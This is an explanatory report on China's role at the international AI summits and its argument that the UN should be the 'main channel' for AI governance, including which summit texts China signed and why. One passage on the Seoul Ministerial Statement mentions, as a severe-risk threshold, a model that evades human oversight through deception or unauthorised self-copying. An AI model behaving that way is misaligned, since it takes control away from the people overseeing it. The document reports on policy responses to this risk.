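# China at the AI summits and its case for the United Nations as the main channel

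## What are the AI summits, and what does China mean by the UN as the "main channel"?

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The British government began the series, and China has attended every summit. But Chinese officials maintain that the United Nations (UN) should be the "main channel" for working out international rules and institutions for AI.

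### How a summit works

The AI summit series has no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent secretariat, so the host government draws up the guest list, sets the agenda and drafts the declaration it wants its guests to join. The participants at Bletchley wanted a new summit every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The gap was six months at first, but then grew to nine and then twelve.

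| Place | Date | Host | Title and theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit: risks of the most advanced models |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit: safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit: safety as one topic among several |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit: access to AI and its uses in development |

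Each later host moved the summits a little further from Britain's focus on safety. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, opened the Seoul summit by promising to widen the discussion beyond safety. Before the Paris summit, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. By the New Delhi summit, the first in the Global South, some policymakers saw a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune magazine in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

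The host's control of the guest list matters most for China. For the Seoul summit, the organisers reused the Bletchley list and invited China to the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' session. China had no rule to appeal to, because the summits have no formal membership that would give a country the right to attend.

The summit declarations are not legally binding. A government joins by letting the host add its name, and no parliament ratifies the text. Joining is a political act that publicly associates the government with the text and with the others that joined.

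In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, all 193 member states have a seat and one vote each, and no host can leave a country out. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations too, though. 江 and 姜 (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue for the UN's role in the Chinese-language article *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* and concede that the UN's tools for AI are mostly soft ones: policy guides, ethical norms and voluntary pledges. States that prefer the Assembly don't get stronger law, but they get a forum where votes count and developing countries hold the majority.

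The Assembly also came late to the subject. When Britain invited countries to the Bletchley summit, the UN had no comparable meeting. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, proposed by the United States, and a second in July 2024, proposed by China. In August 2025 it agreed to set up a scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that first met in July 2026.

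### China's position before the summits: July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, held its first meeting on AI. Britain chaired the meeting, and its representative announced that Britain would host "the first major global summit on AI safety" that autumn. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), shows that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke a few turns later and did not mention the plan.

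Zhang told the Council that China supported "the central coordinating role of the United Nations" in drawing up guiding principles for AI. The English exactly matches his original words, 中心协调作用, in the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023). He did not use the Chinese term for "main channel". Two months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used almost the same phrase for the UN's work against terrorism in its *Proposal of the People’s Republic of China on the Reform and Development* (2023). In the summer of 2023, China was therefore applying its general view of the UN's role to a new subject.

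Zhang spent much of the rest of the speech on control, saying that humans must keep the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments" and that each country must remain free to build a system of AI governance that suits its national conditions. Zhang also wanted developing countries to have more "representation, voice and decision-making power".

Zhang's sharpest passage was an attack on "exclusive small clubs" (排他性小圈子, literally "exclusive small circles"). In the UN's translation, "certain developed countries" build such clubs. China's own English version, archived in AGORA as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), has the singular "a certain developed country". The Chinese (个别发达国家) allows either. The English record uses "exclusive clubs" again a little later, but there the Chinese is 小院高墙, "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description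 of its controls on technology exports. Zhang was complaining about states that block other countries' technical development. He did not count the coming British summit among the small circles, and nothing in his words requires that reading.

Other speakers preferred the UN too. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that because global standards were needed, the UN was the ideal place to develop them. He also welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brazil's ambassador argued that the General Assembly, "with its universal composition", was the best forum for a long-term discussion. China was joining an existing argument, which had obvious appeal to states that could not expect an invitation to every small meeting.

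### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China made a fuller statement three months later, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. He was speaking at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. On 23 October Zhang sent the text to Guterres and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The covering letter, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), lists five agenda items for the text, none with AI in its title. The UN issued the document on 30 October, two days before the British summit at Bletchley opened.

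Beijing may have wanted to release its own text before the Bletchley summit, but this is an inference from the dates. China had already scheduled the Forum for October, and neither the letter nor the Initiative mentions Bletchley.

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals, some of which could have appeared in a Western paper on AI safety. China proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and wants developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The text does not specify who would do the testing or whether the system would be national or international.

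Under the second proposal, suppliers of AI products to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), adds that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), a clause missing from the English version. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs. A later proposal favours decisions by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A government could accept all of these proposals and still regulate AI at home largely as it chose.

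The Initiative repeats the July complaint about exclusive groups in more formal language. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", with the Chinese noun 集团 (bloc) in place of the more colloquial "small circles". The next sentence condemns technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". As in July, the stated objection is to groups that hold other countries back. An invitation-only summit is exclusive, but it does not obstruct anyone's AI industry just by meeting. China can therefore attend one without contradicting its position, and can still object if it thinks a summit is being used to hold other countries back.

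The UN is mentioned at the very end, in the same proposal as developing countries. China wants to "increase the representation and voice of developing countries in global AI governance" and to secure equal rights, opportunities and rules for all states. It then supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI".

That last sentence places the discussions within the UN framework, as does the Chinese (在联合国框架下讨论成立, "under the UN framework, discuss establishing"). Neither version states that the resulting institution must itself belong to the UN. This mattered in practice in July 2026, when the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, was founded at China's initiative and outside the UN system.

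China's foreign ministry evidently thought these closing lines important. Its same-day summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), reduced the proposals to five core components. It kept the points on exclusive groups, the UN discussions and help for developing countries, but left out the proposal on suppliers and sovereignty.

### From "coordinating role" to "main channel"

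The phrase "main channel" (主渠道, *zhu qudao*) appears in neither the Chinese nor the English text of the Initiative. 江 and 姜 write at one point that the Initiative stresses the UN as the main channel, but this is true of its spirit at most. They are more careful in their chronology, earlier in the same article. There they write that Xi announced the Initiative in October 2023 and that China afterwards declared its support for the UN's main-channel role on several important occasions, though they do not identify the first of these.

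Chinese officials were using the phrase by 14 May 2024, when they met American officials in Geneva for the two countries' first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a week before the Seoul summit. According to the Chinese account in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government carried on its website, China advocated "the role of the United Nations as the main channel". In the same sentence, China offers closer coordination with other countries, "including the U.S.", on a global framework for AI. Its diplomats evidently saw no conflict in using the phrase at a two-country meeting outside the UN.

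According to 江 and 姜, the position entered official documents through two texts from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) and an action plan of July 2025. Chinese diplomats have kept to it since. The envoy Li Song repeated it in Vienna in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

English readers can easily miss the phrase "main channel" because translators do not always keep it. Geopolitechs, a website on technology and geopolitics, published an unofficial translation of the Geneva readout in which China advocates "the United Nations playing a leading role". Chinese has a separate expression for a leading role, 主导作用, which China had used a year earlier in a submission to the UN, *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场*. That paper, whose English version the foreign ministry posted in May 2023, supported a leading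 role for the UN in digital governance and rule-making, a wider field than AI.

江 and 姜 think the choice of word matters, and they explain the differences in a footnote. They take "main channel" to mean that the UN brings scattered mechanisms together, aligns their norms and provides public safeguards, while other actors cooperate and take part. The term does not, in their view, give one actor exclusive dominance over AI governance. They distinguish it from the strong regulatory authority of a "leader" (主导者) and consider it broader than the technical work of a "coordinator" (协调者). If they are right, China claimed somewhat more for the UN in 2024 than Zhang had in July 2023, and somewhat less than a "leading role" would imply.

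The footnote is the two scholars' interpretation, based partly on diplomatic statements, not an official definition, and Chinese diplomats may well treat the expressions as interchangeable. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva dialogue, Ambassador Fu Cong again spoke of the UN's "central role", as Fortune (2024) reported, because it was "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". This argument rests on the UN's membership and does not require other forums to close.

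Ordinary usage supports the same conclusion, since a main channel implies side channels. If officials had wanted to claim that AI governance belongs only in the UN, they could have said 唯一渠道, "only channel". The phrase they chose ranks the UN first but does not specify what other forums may do, or how much of the work they can handle before the UN stops being the main channel. China can therefore join a summit declaration and repeat the phrase without contradicting itself. The phrase alone also gives other governments little basis for predicting which summit texts China will accept.

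## What did China sign, and what did it leave unsigned?

China joined the main declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. It did not join the intergovernmental texts from Seoul or a second Bletchley text, which covered safety testing. The hosts did not invite China to the session that produced the Seoul leaders' texts, and it may not have had a seat at the Bletchley testing session either. A Chinese official did attend the Seoul ministers' meeting, but China did not join the ministers' statement.

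| Text | China's representative | China | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Joined | Both joined |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, by China's account | Did not join | Both joined |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex, May 2024 | None: no invitation | Did not join | Both joined |
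| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | A "ranking official", name unpublished | Did not join | Both joined |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Joined | Neither joined |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Joined | Both joined |

### Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November 2023, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). That day China, 27 other countries and the European Union (EU) agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The governments accepted that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

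The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names the UN only once, in the phrase "United Nations Sustainable Development Goals". As the setting for future cooperation, it refers four times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The UN is an existing forum, but so are the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and in one passage the phrase expressly includes future AI safety summits. China and Britain could both agree to this wording without settling whether the summits or the UN had priority. "Other relevant initiatives" could also include China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, then two weeks old. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists it among its examples.

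Other parts of the Declaration were also easy for China to accept. Governments could classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which is close to what Zhang Jun had asked for at the Security Council in July. They welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing on the developers of frontier models. The governments' own task was to build "respective risk-based policies", including tools for safety testing, and to collaborate "as appropriate". The text did not require China to test models with anyone else.

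The second day's text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), went further. It came from a smaller meeting that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired on 2 November. Ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, but no Chinese company did. The governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models built in their countries before and after release. The tests would cover threats to national security. Governments would collaborate with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", share results where they could do so securely, and work towards common testing methods.

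It is unclear whether Wu was at that meeting. He was not in the group photograph and appeared at none of the day's public events. His ministry said on 3 November that he had been present. Reuters reported this in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) and took it to mean Sunak's meeting. According to CSIS, however, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting at Bletchley, and the British chair's summary records a separate commitment by "Digital Ministers" to work together on a scientific report about frontier AI. Wu may have been with the ministers and not with the leaders. If so, his ministry was right that he attended on the second day, but he had no part in the session that produced the testing statement.

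Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told Bloomberg TV on the first day that "like-minded countries" would work together in some sessions and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". That explains why Britain might have kept China out of a session, but it doesn't establish whether anyone offered China the testing text. China's ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal and referred questions about the arrangements to the British organisers, who would not discuss individual countries. Reuters also raised diplomatic protocol as a possible explanation, since Wu was junior to the others at the second day's meeting.

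China did accept some cooperation on safety that day. According to the British chair's summary, every country in attendance welcomed the scientific report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead.

### Seoul

The same ten countries and the EU, an inner group within the AI summit series, issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, the day of an online leaders' session. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Australia joined the declaration but did not take part in the session, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

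China was not invited to the leaders' session, The Korea Times reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024), so it could not have joined the leaders' text in the ordinary way. An Associated Press story, carried by Michigan Public as *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), said more neutrally that China "doesn't plan to participate". A South Korean presidential official explained that the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the Bletchley summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. China had attended Bletchley, so this explanation makes sense only if the official meant the leaders' session there.

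The leaders' Declaration covers the UN in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration does. In the full text, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders promise to engage with initiatives "at the UN and its bodies" and welcome the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. They also call for the protection of "democratic values" and support the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they plan a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. Members might share evaluations and information about what particular models can do.

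China also did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and this absence is harder to explain because China sent a delegate to the technology ministers' in-person meeting on 22 May. The Korea Times reported only that a "ranking official" would come, and neither the British nor the Japanese government's account of the meeting names the delegate. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". It also lists the statement's signatories as 27 countries and the EU, without China.

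The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official attendance list, lists twenty governments. All of them except China joined the statement. A single page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications covers both attendance and adoption, and it shows the same result. MLex, a regulatory news service, also reported on the day that China was present but not part of the agreements.

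A government did not need to be at the meeting to join the Ministerial Statement. Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria joined without appearing on the attendance list. Governments could also join late, at least for the earlier Bletchley Declaration, which New Zealand joined in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. An administrative slip or a shortage of time is therefore unlikely to explain why China did not join the statement.

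The ministers had gone well beyond Bletchley in two respects:

- **Risk thresholds.** They planned to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be "severe" unless someone took steps to reduce them. Their examples were a model that gives meaningful help to people making chemical or biological weapons and a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.
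- **Shared testing.** They recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. Through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", they planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on guidelines for safety testing.

These were plans, hedged with phrases such as "as appropriate", but a government that joined was still agreeing to work with the United States and its allies on common tests and danger levels. The ministers also left out the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about national circumstances, although they referred to "applicable domestic and international frameworks" and to their "different domestic capacities".

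The published lists show that China did not sign the summit's ministerial statement, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024) says Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements". The confusion may come from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that joined fifteen others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary company pledges announced at the summit. A company's pledge does not bind its government or count as its government's signature.

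In September 2024, Seoul also hosted a summit on military AI, known as REAIM, which is not part of the AI summit series. China was among about thirty countries present that did not endorse the summit's "blueprint", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

### Paris

China sent a much more senior figure to Paris in February 2025: Zhang Guoqing, one of the premier's four deputies. Paris was a full-scale summit for heads of state and government, unlike Seoul, which the organisers had billed as an interim meeting. France and China had also prepared the ground. Presidents Macron and Xi had included AI governance in a joint statement the previous May, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes in a review of the year. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance.)

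China signed the Paris statement along with 57 other states, the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The United States and Britain are not on the list. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that a British spokesperson complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech.

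The Paris text was much closer to China's stated position than the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. They also wanted to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity. But the text does not use the phrase "main channel" or rank the UN above other bodies. Its list of existing work on AI begins with General Assembly resolutions and also includes the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20.

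In the Paris statement, safety had shrunk to a short paragraph. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The Seoul ministers had hoped for proposals on risk thresholds by then, but the statement contains none. China could therefore praise the Seoul summit in general terms without taking on the work it had declined to join there.

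Chinese officials readily publicized this signature. Dai Bing, China's ambassador in Seoul, posted on X that China, Korea and France had signed the statement along with many others, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* (2025). Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that Chinese institutions also used the occasion to launch the China AI Safety & Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute.

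### New Delhi

China joined the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States and Britain, neither of which had joined the Paris statement. China's representative at New Delhi in February 2026 was Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026), an account of a UN meeting that May, lists him with the same title.

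Chen held the same rank as Wu had at Bletchley, and China signed the main text, so TIME magazine's report that China was "all but absent" from the summit is misleading about its official role. The description may be fair about China's visibility, especially after a vice premier had gone to Paris. The summit coincided with the Lunar New Year holiday, which may have kept some Chinese participants at home.

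### Which explanations fit?

China did not sign the Seoul Declaration and its annex because it was not invited to the leaders' session, and the lack of an invitation probably also explains why it did not sign the Bletchley testing statement. It does not explain why China left the Seoul Ministerial Statement unsigned. China could have declined the ministers' text in protest at its exclusion from the leaders' session the day before, and no evidence rules this out. But exclusion from an inner session had not kept China from signing at Bletchley, where it joined the Declaration on the same day that Dowden said publicly that some sessions might not be suitable for it.

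China's decisions about what to sign did not consistently match or oppose those of the United States. Both governments joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but the United States joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement without China, and China joined the Paris statement without the United States. American policy was also hard to predict from American rhetoric. At a Security Council meeting in 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control of AI, as quoted in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The United States joined the New Delhi Declaration a few months later.

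References to the UN do not explain which texts China signed either. If China required a text to promote the UN, it should have refused the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions only the UN's development goals. The Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign, mentions those goals and a Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction. The ministers also promised to work with developing countries and encouraged them to take part in governance, so wording about development does not explain China's choice. These themes may help explain why Chinese officials were so pleased with the Paris statement.

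References to human rights seem unlikely to have been the obstacle, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and in Paris it endorsed AI that is "human rights based". The Seoul leaders' Declaration includes the phrase "democratic values", but the ministers' statement does not.

Joint testing best explains which texts China joined. China is missing from all three texts in which governments planned to develop tests or evaluations together: the Bletchley testing statement, the Seoul Statement of Intent and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It joined the Bletchley Declaration, which left each government to its own policies, and the Paris statement, which had no programme of joint testing. The ministers' session in Seoul was also largely about joint testing. It included presentations by existing safety institutes and a discussion of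 international cooperation on testing, according to Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke there.

If testing was the obstacle, China probably objected to the partners and the sharing, because it has no general objection to testing AI. Concordia AI's review for 2024 describes a Chinese registration system in which regulators get access to chatbots and image generators before release and check how they perform. Two months before the Seoul summit, China also co-sponsored the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which covered testing and evaluation. China lacked a national AI safety institute at the time, but so did most of the countries that joined the Ministerial Statement, and the words "other relevant institutions" would have covered the state-backed Chinese laboratories that Tse described to the ministers. More plausibly, China worried that shared datasets and common thresholds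 would tie it to methods designed mainly by the inner group, or show its rivals something about Chinese models. That is an inference, and no Chinese official is known to have said it.

The three missing signatures are also weaker evidence for the testing explanation than they seem. China was not invited to the session that produced one of those texts and may not have been invited to the session that produced another, so the Ministerial Statement is the only one China clearly chose not to sign. That one case is not enough to tell whether China objected to joint testing, objected to the thresholds, or was annoyed about the leaders' session.

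China has given no known official reason for the Seoul decision. The state-owned China Daily's report on the summit, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), does not give one either. It lists the members of the inner group that adopted the leaders' Declaration and reports Zhipu's pledge, but does not mention the Ministerial Statement.

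## How do Chinese officials reconcile the summits with the UN?

No Chinese official appears to have explained in one place how the AI summits fit with the UN's role as the main channel, so most of the reasoning has to be drawn from speeches, press answers and one newspaper article. Officials treat the UN as the main channel but not the only one. They use summits to promote Chinese and UN proposals, and they favour forums that are open and give developing countries a voice.

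Officials have made only the point about promotion when discussing the summits themselves. When they said that China can use another channel alongside the UN, they meant talks with the United States. Their complaints about closed groups mostly concern access to technology. Applying either of the other two arguments to the summits is an inference.

### "Main" does not mean "only"

The clearest statement came on 28 September 2026, just after China and the United States had decided to set up a dialogue on AI. A reporter suggested to the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, that a two-country mechanism was closer to the model the Americans advocate. The reporter asked whether China's position had shifted and whether the dialogue could provide a sufficient framework for governing AI globally.

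Guo replied that China consistently wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, calling the dialogue "an important pathway" for developing AI for good globally. He did not directly answer either question, though "consistently" implies that China's position had not changed. In the Chinese report of his answer, the UN is the 主渠道 (main channel) and the dialogue with Washington is simply a 渠道 (channel).

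Guo had defended the talks in similar terms in May. He said China and the United States, as two leading AI powers, needed to work together so that AI would serve the "common welfare of the international community", as quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

No official is known to have explicitly said the same of the summits. Guo came closest on 15 September 2026, when he said that China supports the UN as the main channel and also takes part responsibly in the multilateral governance of AI, according to Xinhua's English report, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese report uses the phrase 多边人工智能治理进程, "multilateral AI governance processes", which could easily include the summits. But Guo named no forum, and he was answering a question about American technology executives who wanted to slow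 AI development.

Two documents that China joined go further than its spokespeople have in reconciling the summits with the UN. In a May 2024 declaration, Xi and Macron agreed to make AI governance initiatives work together, "building on work done at the UN level" (Xinhua, *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The declaration also says that China is willing to take part in the Paris summit and its preparation (Global Times, *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer*, 2024). In the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories wanted governance efforts to complement each other and avoid duplication. China accepted both texts, but the wording may not have been its idea, because it negotiated the declaration with France and France hosted the Paris summit.

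China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), from the World AI Conference of July 2025, also leaves room for other forums. One of its points treats the UN as the main channel, and another calls for using "various mechanisms and platforms" for international dialogue on AI governance. The plan does not mention the summits.

Chinese diplomats use "main channel" for other bodies too. On 7 February 2025, the spokesperson Lin Jian supported the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as "the main channel in mediation on the Myanmar issue", and in the same answer he supported consultations among Myanmar's own parties (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*, 2025). So in ordinary Chinese diplomatic usage, a main channel can exist alongside other channels.

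The Fudan scholars 江 and 姜 accept this for AI, but they also see a danger that Chinese officials seldom discuss. Efforts outside the UN can produce good practices, but they compete with it for governments' attention. Small groups that started earlier, coordinate faster and have more interests in common may leave some member states indifferent to the UN's work, or lead them to abandon it. 江 and 姜 are referring to the EU, the OECD and the G7. They do not discuss the AI summit series as a rival, and mention the Paris summit only to date a French investment announcement. But the summits also started before the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and take up ministers' time. If the argument holds for the OECD, it should also hold for the summits, which China attends.

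### Summits as places to promote proposals

At Bletchley, the Chinese delegation under Wu Zhaohui called the summit "an important platform for dialogue", according to Xinhua. The delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, planned separate talks with other countries, and hoped to contribute to "an international mechanism with universal participation". The summit, with 28 invited countries, did not fit that description. The delegation did not name the UN in Xinhua's account, but the UN is the obvious candidate for such a mechanism.

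China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, did name the Initiative ten days later, in an article for The Times. Zheng (2023), in *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article*, began with Bletchley, where leading players had explained their positions, and wrote that it was time for China "to outline our own vision". He then summarised the Initiative, including its closing support for UN discussions about an international AI institution. Zheng used the publicity around a British summit to argue for a UN process, and evidently saw nothing awkward in that. He also repeated China's objection to exclusive groups, without suggesting that Bletchley was one.

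Before the Paris summit, China Daily asked Lin Jian what China expected from it. He said that "through this Summit" China looked forward to building consensus and "actively advancing the implementation of the U.N. Global Digital Compact". He was describing a summit outside the UN as a way to advance the UN's own programme. This is the closest any official has come to reconciling the two, although he was speaking only of the Paris summit.

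Zhang Guoqing kept to Chinese proposals in Paris a few days later. He presented the Initiative and invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai that month, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). In New Delhi, Chen Jiachang presented the Initiative again and said that China would work with all countries to carry out the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building. This was reported by I-AIIG (2026), an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing that had an expert in the Chinese delegation. China had proposed the resolution, so Chen was promoting a UN text that began as a Chinese proposal. Less than three months later, he said at UN headquarters that China promotes AI governance within the UN framework, according to Minlu Zhang's China Daily report *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (2026).

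These accounts of what Wu, Zhang and Chen said at the summits do not include the phrase "main channel". News reports shorten speeches, so the officials may have used it. Or they may have left it out because they thought it tactless to tell a host that the real work belonged somewhere else.

Attending the summits also helps China argue that other governments are the ones blocking cooperation. At a side event in Paris, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was asked why China had no AI safety institute. She described the new Chinese network that does similar work and pointed out that China had taken part in the Bletchley summit, according to *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua. In a newspaper version of her remarks, she complained that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms". Fu no longer speaks for the government, but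 her complaint would be harder to make if China had stayed away from the summits.

### Open forums and small circles

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave the fullest recent version of the small-circles argument in the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's Chinese report gives it in several steps:

- Every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, according to its needs and the market.
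- Some states piece together exclusive small circles in technology and force others to take sides.
- This slows technical progress everywhere and harms the development of small and medium-sized countries in particular.
- It also splits technical standards and leaves systems incompatible, which Fu called a serious hidden danger to global security.

Later in the speech, Fu supported the UN as the main channel and asked for more representation and a greater say for developing countries. He then invited more countries to join the Chinese-led WAICO, which he called an "open platform" (开放平台).

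These remarks suggest a test for any forum: whether others can join and whether developing countries have a say in it. Other officials have used parts of the same test. When the UN launched the Global Dialogue, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). The spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's own projects, including WAICO, were meant to create an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment", as quoted in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). In the December *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries supported more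 representation for developing countries "in all governance platforms", which would cover the summits.

However, none of these officials applied the test to the summits. The small circles Fu referred to restrict who can buy and sell technology. His colleague Jia Guide had the same kind of circle in mind at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, when he said that countries should be able to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

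Zeng Yi, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who attended the Bletchley summit, told the Chinese-language Global Times that it was not a Western-only meeting. He had said in a round-table session there that the next summit would be better with forty or more countries. But he thought only the UN was really suitable for the deepest and most inclusive governance of AI (崔 and 陈, 2023, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*).

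For Zeng, then, inclusiveness is a matter of degree. A summit can improve by inviting more countries, and the UN is the most inclusive forum. This is probably the most coherent way to reconcile China's two positions, but Zeng is not a government spokesperson. He also had a stake in both, since he sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and later helped draft the declaration between Xi and Macron, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*.

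### Discussion anywhere, rules at the UN?

In answer to a question on 4 November 2026, Mao Ning rejected a British warning that China was highly likely to use AI often for hacking by 2028. She said that the cybersecurity risks of AI were a common challenge and that countries should draw up new international rules for them under the UN framework (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

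Her remark suggests a division of labour in which governments can discuss AI anywhere but should make the rules at the UN. Some other statements are consistent with this. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, called the UN-centred system "irreplaceable". Directly after describing the UN as the main channel, Sun Xiaobo said that China had been advocating "universally accepted international rules". According to China Daily (2026), Fu Cong said in July 2026 that China would consult other countries through the UN on the major issues in AI governance. WAICO would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work through capacity-building, policy dialogue and technical cooperation.

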